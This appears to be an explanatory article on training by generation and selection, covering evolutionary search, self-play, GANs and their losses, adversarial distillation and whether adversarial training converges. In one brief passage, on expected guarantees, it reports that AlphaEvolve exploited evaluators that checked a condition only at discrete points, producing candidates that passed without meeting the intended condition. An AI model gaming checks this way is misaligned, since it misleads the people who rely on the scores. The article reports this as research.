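# Training by generating and selecting: what adversarial and evolutionary methods do and do not guarantee

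## What does it mean for one part of a system to propose and another to select?

Many artificial intelligence systems come from a loop in which a generator proposes candidates and a selector scores them or decides which ones survive. A candidate can be an image, a move in a board game, a computer program or the shape of a nozzle. After each round, the scores either change the generator or determine which candidates it works from next, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times. People build the generator and selector and choose the starting point, but they do not design the result step by step and sometimes do not understand it.

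Several methods use this loop. An evolutionary algorithm varies a pool of designs and keeps the better ones. In self-play, a game-playing program improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to produce data, such as images, that a second network cannot tell from real data. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses a large language model (LLM) to rewrite computer programs and keeps the rewrites that score well.

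*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a mathematician wants a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, that has 50 points and as many lines as possible but no triangles or closed loops of four lines. The simplest search starts from a random graph and adds or removes one line. It then counts the lines, subtracts a penalty for every forbidden shape, and keeps the change if the total went up. The generator does little more than choose a line at random, and the selector only does arithmetic. The search stops when no single change raises the total, which can happen when the graph is still far from the best possible.

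Evolutionary algorithms usually keep many candidates at once, called the population, and rank them by a score called fitness. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe the general form as creating and evaluating a population, then repeatedly varying it, evaluating the new members and selecting among them. In a genetic algorithm, the best-known variety, each candidate is traditionally a string of zeros and ones. Mutation occasionally flips a digit, and recombination builds a new string from pieces of two old ones.

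When variation is blind, all the direction in the search comes from the selector discarding candidates. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, consider the extreme case in which every new candidate survives to become a parent. The population then drifts at random through the space of possibilities, because nothing in the process favours good candidates over bad ones. A language model generates candidates less blindly, since its edits already reflect a good deal of knowledge about code, but it still needs a selector to separate the edits that work from those that only look plausible.

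### Networks, losses and gradients

GANs and self-play use neural networks as the proposer, the selector, or both. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training means changing the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from what its builders want. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. Training can then use gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the opposite direction by replacing each weight *w* with *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. This avoids trial and error over individual weights, which matters when a network has millions of them.

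A GAN's generator makes each image from random numbers rather than picking it from a stored set. It therefore defines a probability distribution, which assigns chances to all the possible outputs. Training aims to make this distribution match the one that the real images came from.

The selector in a GAN is the discriminator, a network that learns to tell real data from generated data. In the simplest version, the generator and discriminator play a zero-sum game, which the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs defines as one where the players' costs always add up to zero.

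### Where versions of the loop differ

Much of what anyone can promise about such a system depends on its selector, and selectors differ on three points.

A selector can be fixed or learned. People write or choose a fixed selector in advance, such as the arithmetic that scores a graph or the rules that decide who has won at Go. A learned selector, such as a discriminator, gets its criteria from data.

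The selector may also change while the generator is training. A learned selector need not change, because an engineer can train it first and then freeze it. If the selector is fixed and its measurements are free of noise, old scores remain valid, so the best score cannot fall in a search that always keeps its best candidate. If the selector changes, this guarantee no longer holds, because a candidate that scored well early on may score badly later, even if the candidate itself is the same. As a compromise, *VeriEvolve* (2026), a method for evolving the workflows of AI agents that use software tools, freezes its evaluator (the program that runs and scores each candidate) during each search and revises it only between searches.

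Selectors also differ in what they return. A discriminator is itself a network, so the training program can work backwards through it to compute a gradient, which gives the generator a direction by showing how each pixel of a generated image should change to look more real. The graph search gets only a total. A total of 170 doesn't show which line to add next, so the search has to try changes and see, which takes a great many trials. But anything that yields a number can serve as the selector, including a physical instrument or a simulation that nobody can differentiate. Bäck and colleagues count these modest requirements among the main strengths of the evolutionary approach.

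| Method | What selects | Learned or fixed? | Changes during training? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | The discriminator, a network | Learned | Yes | A gradient |
| Genetic algorithm | A fitness function, usually a program | Fixed | Usually not | A score |
| Self-play in Go | The rules, applied to a game against the system itself | Rules fixed, opponent learned | Rules no, opponent yes | A game result |
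| AlphaEvolve | An evaluator, usually supplied by the user | Fixed | No | One or more scores |

The self-play row needs more than a one-word answer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Fixed rules score each finished game as −1, 0 or +1. But whether a style of play earns +1 depends on the opponent, and the opponent is the same network, which keeps improving.

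The result of a game is also just a score, yet AlphaZero learns by gradient descent. One term of its loss is (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the result and *v* is the network's forecast of it. The gradient of that term is computed through the player's own network, not through the rules of Go. So a system can use gradients elsewhere even if its selector returns only a score and supplies no gradient itself.

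A system can even select without a separate selection step. In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, a newly trained player replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always generates its games with the latest weights. The results of games still do the selecting, but through small changes to the weights rather than by replacing one whole player with another.

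The distinction between a score and a direction is also not sharp. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the cylinders that touch, presumably because a near miss then scores higher than a wide one.

A language model can also compare two candidate procedures and describe how to improve them. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field, a 2024 system called ReEvo does this, and its developers call the written advice "verbal gradients". The term overstates the similarity, because written advice can be wrong, whereas a true gradient guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss (unless the gradient is zero).

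### The selector is often not a network

In most evolutionary methods, the selector is a fixed program that does not adapt. People often picture it as a second neural network competing with the first because GANs are such a familiar example. AlphaEvolve uses a very large language model to generate candidate programs, but Georgiev and colleagues describe its evaluator as "a deterministic piece of code". The evaluator runs each candidate and assigns it a number.

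There are exceptions in both directions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lets users add grades from a language model for qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as a program's simplicity. The selector then includes a network, but that network doesn't have to train during the search. *Janus* (2026) uses a selector that does learn, for problems where each real test of a candidate takes substantial resources. An LLM writes ordinary programs that serve as stand-in evaluators and take fewer resources to run. These programs evolve alongside the algorithms they score, and the system refits their adjustable parameters to the record of real outcomes, so the selector learns without being a network.

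A fixed program can do the selecting only if somebody can write it. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments, and they concentrate on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems, where a program can usually do the grading. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* finds the same pattern among systems that use LLMs to search for heuristics. These systems have succeeded mostly on problems such as packing, routing and scheduling, where evaluation is quick and reliable.

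### Origins

In the earliest work on evolution strategies, selection depended on measurements of a physical object rather than on a program. In June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin set out to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent flow of air. According to Beyer and Schwefel (Schwefel was one of the students), they followed two rules: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and keep the new setting unless it measures worse than the old one. The measurements were noisy and the problem probably had many local optima, but this procedure beat both a method that adjusted one variable at a time and a method that tried to follow a gradient.

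The students later evolved a nozzle for hot water under pressure, and this time the method also varied the number of sections in the nozzle. The result was an early example of an effective design that nobody had reached by reasoning. It performed unexpectedly well, and its shape was so strange that it took a while before anyone could explain the flow inside it.

Related work began in the United States at about the same time. Lawrence Fogel, in San Diego, evolved simple abstract machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. John Holland, in Ann Arbor, developed genetic algorithms, publishing a first paper in 1962 and the standard book in 1975. Bäck and colleagues trace the field to the late 1950s and attribute its long obscurity largely to the lack of powerful computers. The separate schools had little contact until the early 1990s.

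Among adversarial methods, programs that learned by playing against themselves date from 1959. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, reviews his 1990 design, in which one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. Training reduces the predictor's errors but rewards the first network for them, so the first network learns to choose actions whose effects the predictor does not yet predict well.

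*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN under that name and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Schmidhuber argues that the GAN is just the 1990 scheme in an environment that returns 1 if an output belongs to the training data and 0 otherwise. His argument holds, but only with an extra rule that replaces the generated output with a real example in a set share of trials. Whether a known principle plus that rule counts as a new invention affects only who gets credit, since the mechanism is the same either way.

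### Five guarantees a reader might expect

On learning that a system came out of such a loop, a reader could reasonably expect any of the following.

1. The search succeeds: given enough time, the loop finds a good candidate.
2. Training settles: the generator and the selector reach a stable state and do not chase each other forever.
3. The output matches the data: a generator that fools its selector reproduces the real variety of the data, in the right proportions.
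4. A high score means the task was done: the candidate did what the selector's author had in mind, and did not profit from a flaw in the scoring.
5. Behaviour holds on untested inputs: what the system did under selection, it will also do in situations that the selector never covered.

Not every item applies to every method. A genetic algorithm that shapes a nozzle has no data to match, and settling is a much milder problem for a search with a fixed selector than for two networks that keep adjusting to each other.

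In practice, a search can also settle without succeeding. In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel ran the two-rule Berlin procedure on a simple mathematical ridge, using changes made in discrete steps. Beyer and Schwefel report that the procedure could get stuck at certain points because all the neighbouring positions were worse and the larger jumps that would have helped were improbable or impossible.

The fourth item can fail even when the first two seem to hold. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that were meant to enforce a condition everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but checked it only at a discrete set of points. A candidate can pass such a check and still break the condition between those points.

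## How does a generator learn from a discriminator?

A GAN's generator never receives a real image. Everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator's gradient, so training depends on how informative that gradient is. Goodfellow and colleagues describe one round of training roughly as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random noise vectors *z* and run the generator G on them to get generated images G(*z*). Draw an equally large batch of real images *x*.
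2. Run the discriminator D on both batches. For each image it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.
3. Change the discriminator's weights slightly, so that its output rises on the real images and falls on the generated ones.
4. Draw fresh noise, generate new images and run the discriminator on those. Hold its weights still and change the generator's weights slightly, in the direction that raises the discriminator's output.

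The last step uses the chain rule from calculus. The effect of one generator weight on the loss is a product of three factors, summed over the pixels: how the weight changes the pixel, how the pixel changes the discriminator's output, and how that output changes the loss. Only the middle factor carries information about what real images look like. If it is zero for every pixel, the generator's weights do not change, even if its images are bad.

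Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but they used one in their experiments because that required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take far too much computation. On a finite dataset, the discriminator would also overfit, learning the particular training images rather than what separates real images from generated ones.

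### What the generator minimises

Both networks work on the same number, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

min over G, max over D: *V*(D, G) = E[log D(*x*)] + E[log(1 − D(G(*z*)))]

Here E means an average, over real images in the first term and over noise in the second, and the logarithms are natural. This is a minimax game, in which the aim is to find the generator that minimizes the highest value any discriminator can reach against it.

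To find that reply, take one possible image *x* and write *p* for its probability in the real data and *q* for its probability under the generator. (For continuous data these are densities, and the sums below become integrals.) The image contributes *p* log D + *q* log(1 − D) to the total. Setting the derivative *p*/D − *q*/(1 − D) to zero gives the best possible output:

D\*(*x*) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

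If an image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. If the two distributions are identical, the best discriminator gives every image a probability of 0.5.

Putting D\* back into the objective shows what the generator faces. Let *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 be the distribution halfway between the two. Each fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) is then half of *p*/*m*, and the two halves contribute −log 2 each, so that

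*V*(D\*, G) = −log 4 + KL(*p*‖*m*) + KL(*q*‖*m*) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(*p*, *q*)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*m*), is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) over all images. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two KL terms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator therefore minimises the JSD, and its objective reaches the minimum of −log 4 only when its distribution equals that of the data.

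A case with two possible outcomes makes this concrete.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Data, *p* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Generator, *q* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best discriminator, *p*/(*p* + *q*) | 0.615 | 0.286 |

The objective is 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714, or about −1.285. The minimum is −log 4, about −1.386. The gap of 0.101 is twice the divergence, so the divergence is about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

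The generator can lower the objective by producing A more often, since the discriminator rates A higher. If it moves to (0.6, 0.4) and the discriminator adjusts fully, the divergence drops to about 0.024. But if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator minimizes the objective by always producing A. Once the discriminator adjusts, the divergence is 0.075, worse than at the start. Training therefore alternates small updates to the two networks.

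### What the theorem assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training converges to this minimum, under conditions that no real GAN meets.

- The networks have unlimited capacity. The discriminator can be any function at all, and the generator can produce any distribution. The proof also adjusts the probabilities *q* directly, in small steps. The objective is convex in *q*, which means that going downhill leads to the bottom. It is generally not convex in a network's weights, which are what training actually changes.
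- The data are unlimited, because the averages run over the true distribution. With a finite training set, the same argument leads to a generator that reproduces only the training images, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, point out.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Otherwise *V* does not equal the expression above, and the generator is following the slope of something other than the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

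The theorem shows what the generator should learn, but not why a practical GAN would learn it. Goodfellow and colleagues concede this and point to how well such networks perform in practice. Training can still fail to converge, and a discriminator of limited size can miss differences between the real and generated distributions.

### When the discriminator is too good

Training the discriminator more makes the original objective harder to use, even though it would seem to help satisfy the third assumption. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so log(1 − D) becomes nearly flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from.

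The generator's loss, log(1 − D), is nearly flat when the discriminator confidently rejects an image. The discriminator computes a raw score *a*, which can be any number, and converts it to D = 1/(1 + e^−*a*). The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to *a* is −D, so the generator gets the weakest signal for improving the images that score lowest. If the discriminator gives an image 0.001, the size of that signal is also 0.001.

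Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator minimise −log D(G(*z*)) instead, now called the non-saturating loss. Its derivative is −(1 − D), or −0.999 for the same image. The gradient for any single image still points in the same direction, but the images that the discriminator scores lowest now get the most weight.

Even with the last factor in the chain rule repaired, the middle factor, the discriminator's response to changes in the pixels, can still be zero. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why. If the noise vector has 100 numbers, the generated images lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, inside a space that has 12,288 dimensions for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Real images probably lie on low-dimensional surfaces too. Two such surfaces almost never overlap in more than a negligible fraction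 of their points, so a perfect discriminator exists that outputs 1 on practically every real image and 0 on practically every generated one. Its gradient is zero around nearly all of these images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions is at its maximum of log 2 even if the two surfaces are very close together.

They checked this on a DCGAN, an early GAN for images, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in under 50 iterations, even when the generated images already looked very good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and updates based on it made the images visibly worse.

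The non-saturating loss also changes the target. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that when the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of this loss is that of KL(*q*‖*p*) − 2 · JSD(*p*, *q*). Because of its minus sign, the JSD term pushes the distributions apart, which is undesirable. The KL term penalizes fake-looking images very heavily and leaving out part of the data very lightly, which fits the reputation of GANs for sharp pictures with too little variety.

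One proposed remedy for the vanishing gradient is to add random noise to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. The noise spreads the thin surface on which each set of images lies into a cloud, and the two clouds overlap, which restores the gradient. Much of the later work uses versions of this idea.

### The Wasserstein loss

Another remedy is to measure the gap between the distributions with the Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance, as *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) does. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. In the two-outcome example, 0.3 of the probability has to move from B to A, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 if the outcomes lie one unit apart and 3 if they lie ten units apart. The Jensen–Shannon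 divergence is 0.051 either way, because it ignores how far apart outcomes are.

"Wasserstein GAN" gives an example in which the real data lie along a vertical line segment and the generated data lie along a parallel one, shifted sideways by θ. The Wasserstein distance between them is |θ|, so whenever the segments are apart, its slope gives the direction in which to move the generated data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, where it is 0. Its slope is therefore zero whenever the segments are apart, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow.

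Computing the distance directly would mean searching over every possible way of moving the earth. A known theorem gives an equivalent form that a network can approximate:

*W*(*p*, *q*) = max over *f* of E[*f*(*x*)] − E[*f*(G(*z*))]

The maximum runs over all functions *f* whose output never changes faster than their input (1-Lipschitz functions). A network called the critic serves as *f*. It returns any real number rather than a probability, and is trained to make its average output on real images exceed its average on generated ones by as much as possible. The limit on its slope stops it from inflating its scores, and from rising steeply in one place while staying flat on both sides. More training therefore improves the gradient from the critic, whereas it would ruin the gradient from a discriminator. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update, and found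 that its estimate of the distance tracked the visible quality of the images.

The weak point of a Wasserstein GAN is how it limits the slope of its critic, the discriminator that estimates the distance between real and generated data. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, and called this "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. Wide clipping limits make the critic slow to train, and narrow ones can bring back vanishing gradients. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) notes that clipping also allows only some of the functions that satisfy a slope limit, so the critic estimates the distance only roughly. It instead penalised the critic when the size of its gradient departed from 1. But once the generator has matched the data, a slope of 1 keeps pushing it away from the right answer.

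### Simplified GANs

By the early 2020s, diffusion models had displaced GANs in most image generation. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it, typically over tens or hundreds of passes through a network. Generation is slow, but training is stable because the network has a fixed target at each step. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability.

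Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that outdated losses and architectures caused the trouble. Their model, R3GAN, trains its discriminator on pairs of one real and one generated image. The loss is −log σ(D(*x*) − D(G(*z*))), where σ is the squashing function from above and D is now the raw score, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Two penalties push the discriminator's slope towards zero, one on real images and one on generated ones. They don't disturb a generator that already matches the data, and they act approximately like adding noise to the images. The proof of convergence covers only training that starts close to the solution.

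Most results in this area use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images as computed by a pretrained image classifier. Lower scores are better. On 256-pixel photographs of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN it started from, and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes. On 64-pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, R3GAN scored 2.09 in one pass, against 2.23 for a diffusion model that needed 79. An older GAN, StyleGAN-XL, scored better, at 1.52, but its discriminator contains a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without improving the images.

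The new loss alone improved quality only slightly. In shorter runs on the faces, removing all of StyleGAN2's tricks worsened its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the layers. They did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it in a narrower setting, to generate images of embryos.

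R3GAN is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels. Lin and colleagues tried a similar loss on a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current large models, and training diverged. After 20 passes through ImageNet at 256 pixels, FID was above 170 at all three penalty strengths they tried. They argue that an adversarial loss determines which images the generator should produce but not which noise vector should produce each image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good ways of matching them. They added a term that penalises the squared distance between each noise vector and its image, and FID after the same number of passes fell to about 54. The term also pulls the output towards plain noise, so they weakened it as training went on.

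The finished model scored 2.38 in a single pass, and a version with 112 layers scored 1.94. These were strong results in late 2025, but in May 2026 *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) lowered the score to 1.29, also in one pass. Its method uses the Wasserstein distance differently and, unlike a GAN, does not rely on training two networks against each other.

### Cutting diffusion models to one or a few steps

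Researchers now often apply adversarial losses to models already trained another way. In distillation, a student model learns to do in one or a few passes what a teacher does in many. Copying the teacher's outputs point by point tends to give blurry images, because the student has too few steps to reproduce them exactly. A discriminator gives the student the easier goal of producing an image that could pass for a real one.

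According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a survey of these methods, the discriminator may compare the student's images with real data or with the teacher's samples. SDXL-Lightning, for example, compares the student's outputs with the teacher's after adding noise to both. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) also trains its discriminator on noised samples, and adds a second loss that matches the student's distribution to the teacher's.

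Such combinations became common because large text-to-image models trained with a purely adversarial loss were unstable and followed prompts poorly. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) made the adversarial loss work alone. Its student starts from the teacher's weights and then trains only against real images. In one pass, the student reached an FID of 11.03 when distilled from the diffusion model SDXL and 13.73 when distilled from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, beating both many-step teachers. These figures come from a set of captioned photographs and are not comparable with ImageNet results. A student can beat its teacher on FID because it trains against real images. On SDXL, ROAD matched the best score of DMD2, a leading rival method, in less than a ninth of the computing time.

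Li and colleagues also found that a discriminator can become less useful to the generator while still clearly separating real from generated images. Their discriminator passes each image through a frozen, pretrained network and then mixes the resulting features at random. With one fixed mixture, image quality improved quickly and later decayed. When they swapped in a new random mixture without retraining, the average gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. The discriminator had learned to tell the images apart only under the original mixture, and the generator had trained against that mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decay.

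Other recent work relies less on the adversarial loss. *AAD-1* (2026), which generates video in one step per frame or group of frames, first trains its student with another distillation loss, because starting with adversarial training is unstable. *FisherDistill* (Bhosale, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned discriminator in the final refinement with a classical statistical formula for the direction that best separates two groups. This closed much of the gap to adversarially refined models, which suggests that part of the benefit of adversarial refinement comes from comparing whole distributions and does not require a trained discriminator.

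### Distilling language models

A language model generates text by picking one word or word fragment at a time, and no gradient can pass back from the discriminator through these discrete choices. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the discriminator's output as a score to train a student model to imitate a teacher. The student answers a prompt, the discriminator rates the answer, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. The discriminator is also trained, with the same pairwise loss as R3GAN, to rate the teacher's answer above the student's. The method needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose internals are secret.

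The usual alternative is to fine-tune the student directly on the teacher's answers, which *SODA* (2026) describes as simple, stable and widely adopted. Chi and colleagues compared the two methods using 200,000 prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. An older model, GPT-4o, graded answers to 500 held-out prompts by comparing them with its own reference answers. The teacher scored 51.7.

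| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The adversarial method scored higher every time, by about 1.5 points on the Qwen models and about half a point on the Llama models. The top score, 52.1, came from a 14-billion-parameter model that had scored 50.0 before any distillation. This scale hardly separates a small model from its much stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so the top score does not show that the student had caught up in general. The comparison between training methods is more informative, and human judges supported it. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time and the other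 model less than 30% of the time.

The gains depended on warming up both the student and the discriminator. Chi and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data while also training the discriminator. When they skipped the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

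## Does adversarial training settle down?

Ordinary training has settled when no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A GAN has two networks with opposed losses, so it has settled when neither network can lower its own loss by changing its weights while the other stays fixed. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, or a local Nash equilibrium if it holds only for small changes.

Whether adversarial training settles depends on whether an equilibrium exists, whether any algorithm can find it in a reasonable time, and whether the usual training rule reaches it. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. In the simplest example, anyone can find the equilibrium by inspection, but gradient steps move away from it.

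### Two numbers that never settle

In this game, one player chooses a number *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large:

min over *x*, max over *y*: *xy*

The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. If either variable is zero, the product is zero whatever the other is, so changing the other gains nothing.

Suppose both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment. The new values are *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* + 0.1*x*. When we square and add them, the cross terms cancel:

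(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01 · (*x*² + *y*²)

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. A run that starts at distance 1 is at distance about 1.64 after 100 steps and has circled the equilibrium about one and a half times. A smaller step size η only slows the spiral, because the factor is 1 + η². With infinitely small steps, the path is a circle.

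If the players take turns instead, as the networks in a GAN usually do, *y* responds to the new *x*. This stops the outward drift, but the two numbers go round a slightly squashed loop forever rather than spiralling inwards.

Switching to Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser and the usual choice for GANs, doesn't help either. Adam sets each step from running averages of past gradients and their squares. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) prove in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that it diverges on *xy* and its many-variable versions, whatever its settings. When Adam minimises a single loss, suitable settings do bring it close to a local minimum.

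### A GAN with two weights

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a tiny GAN with the same problem, called the Dirac-GAN after the Dirac distribution, which is concentrated at a single point. All the real data sit at 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and gives a point *x* the raw score ψ*x*. With the Wasserstein loss and no limit on the slope ψ, the objective is ψθ, which is the *xy* game again. With the original GAN loss, the objective behaves like ψθ/2 near the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0.

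While the generated point is on one side of the data, a steeper line separates the two better, so the discriminator's slope grows. That slope moves the generated point towards the data. The slope is steepest when the point reaches the data, so the point overshoots to the other side. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the cycle repeats.

Letting the discriminator learn at a different speed from the generator did not help. Training with the non-saturating loss does converge if the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly.

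This small example may be relevant to real GANs. An earlier proof guarantees local convergence when the data and the generated images both spread through the whole space. Local convergence means that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough and uses a small enough learning rate. But real images probably lie on thin surfaces, as Arjovsky and Bottou argued. Mescheder and colleagues point out that nothing then pushes the discriminator's slope to zero in the directions that lead off the surface, so even a perfect generator can get a gradient that moves it away from the data.

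The remedy is to penalise the discriminator's slope, as R3GAN does. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty adds a term proportional to ψ² to the discriminator's loss, making its update ψ + 0.1(θ − γψ), where γ sets the penalty's strength. With γ = 1 and a start at θ = 1, ψ = 0, the game is about 0.008 from the equilibrium after 100 simultaneous steps, compared with 1.64 without the penalty. Mescheder and colleagues extend the proof of local convergence to more general GANs. Their results for several methods are as follows.

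| Method | Local convergence, spread-out data | Local convergence, data on thin surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Yes | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN, clipped weights | Not always | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN, slope pushed towards 1 | Not always | Not always |
| Noise added to the images | Yes | Yes |
| Slope pushed towards 0 | Yes | Yes |

The Wasserstein rows are for training with a fixed number of critic updates per generator update, which is how people usually train these models. A Wasserstein GAN does converge if the critic trains to completion before each generator update.

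Modern losses still need a penalty. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on R3GAN's paired loss and found that, without its penalties, training goes round in the same circles.

### Does an equilibrium exist?

The Dirac-GAN has an equilibrium because its generator can reproduce the data exactly. Under the standard losses, a generator that does this always forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives every image the same score. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) consider this case of little practical interest, because such a generator has only memorised its training images, and practical generators are restricted in ways that prevent this.

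They therefore studied a generator that cannot match the data. The data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ greater than 1. The generator applies a linear function to normal noise of standard deviation 1, and a restriction stops it from stretching the noise. They prove that no Nash equilibrium exists in any of these cases:

- the original GAN loss, with an unrestricted discriminator and as many noise dimensions as data dimensions
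- a version of the Wasserstein loss based on squared distances
- the ordinary Wasserstein loss in one dimension

A one-dimensional example with σ = 2 shows why. The generator's best option is a bell curve of width 1 with the same centre as the data. Far from the centre, real points are then more common than generated ones, so the best discriminator gives a point at 0 a probability of 0.33 of being real and a point at 2 a probability of 0.69. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can do better by shifting its whole curve to one side, where the scores are higher. After the shift, a different discriminator does better, and so on.

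The equilibrium returns, at least for the two Wasserstein losses, if the mismatch is reversed so that the data are narrower than the noise and the generator cannot shrink the noise. The critic then gives higher scores to points near the centre. The generator already does as well as it can by staying centred, so neither network can gain by changing.

With a finite amount of data, adversarial training may also have no equilibrium, even if the true generator is among those that training could find. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) proves that, for random signals whose statistics don't change over time, whether an equilibrium exists depends on the discriminator. One natural family of discriminators almost surely gives no equilibrium, while another that respects the signals' symmetry in time gives exactly one, which approaches the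 true generator as the amount of data grows.

### Can an algorithm find one?

Some very simple games have no equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example of minimising (*x* − *y*)² over *x* and maximising it over *y*, with both between 0 and 1. One player gains by moving *x* closer to *y* and the other by moving *y* away from *x*, so at least one can always improve. The paper shows that even deciding whether a game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for it.

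A weaker goal is a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by a small move. If the permitted moves are small enough compared with ε, such points always exist. In the example, *x* = *y* = 0.5 qualifies, because moving *y* by 0.01 gains only 0.0001. Finding these points is equivalent to finding points where gradient descent-ascent, the update rule from the *xy* game, almost stops moving. Their existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a box to itself leaves some point unmoved but doesn't identify that point.

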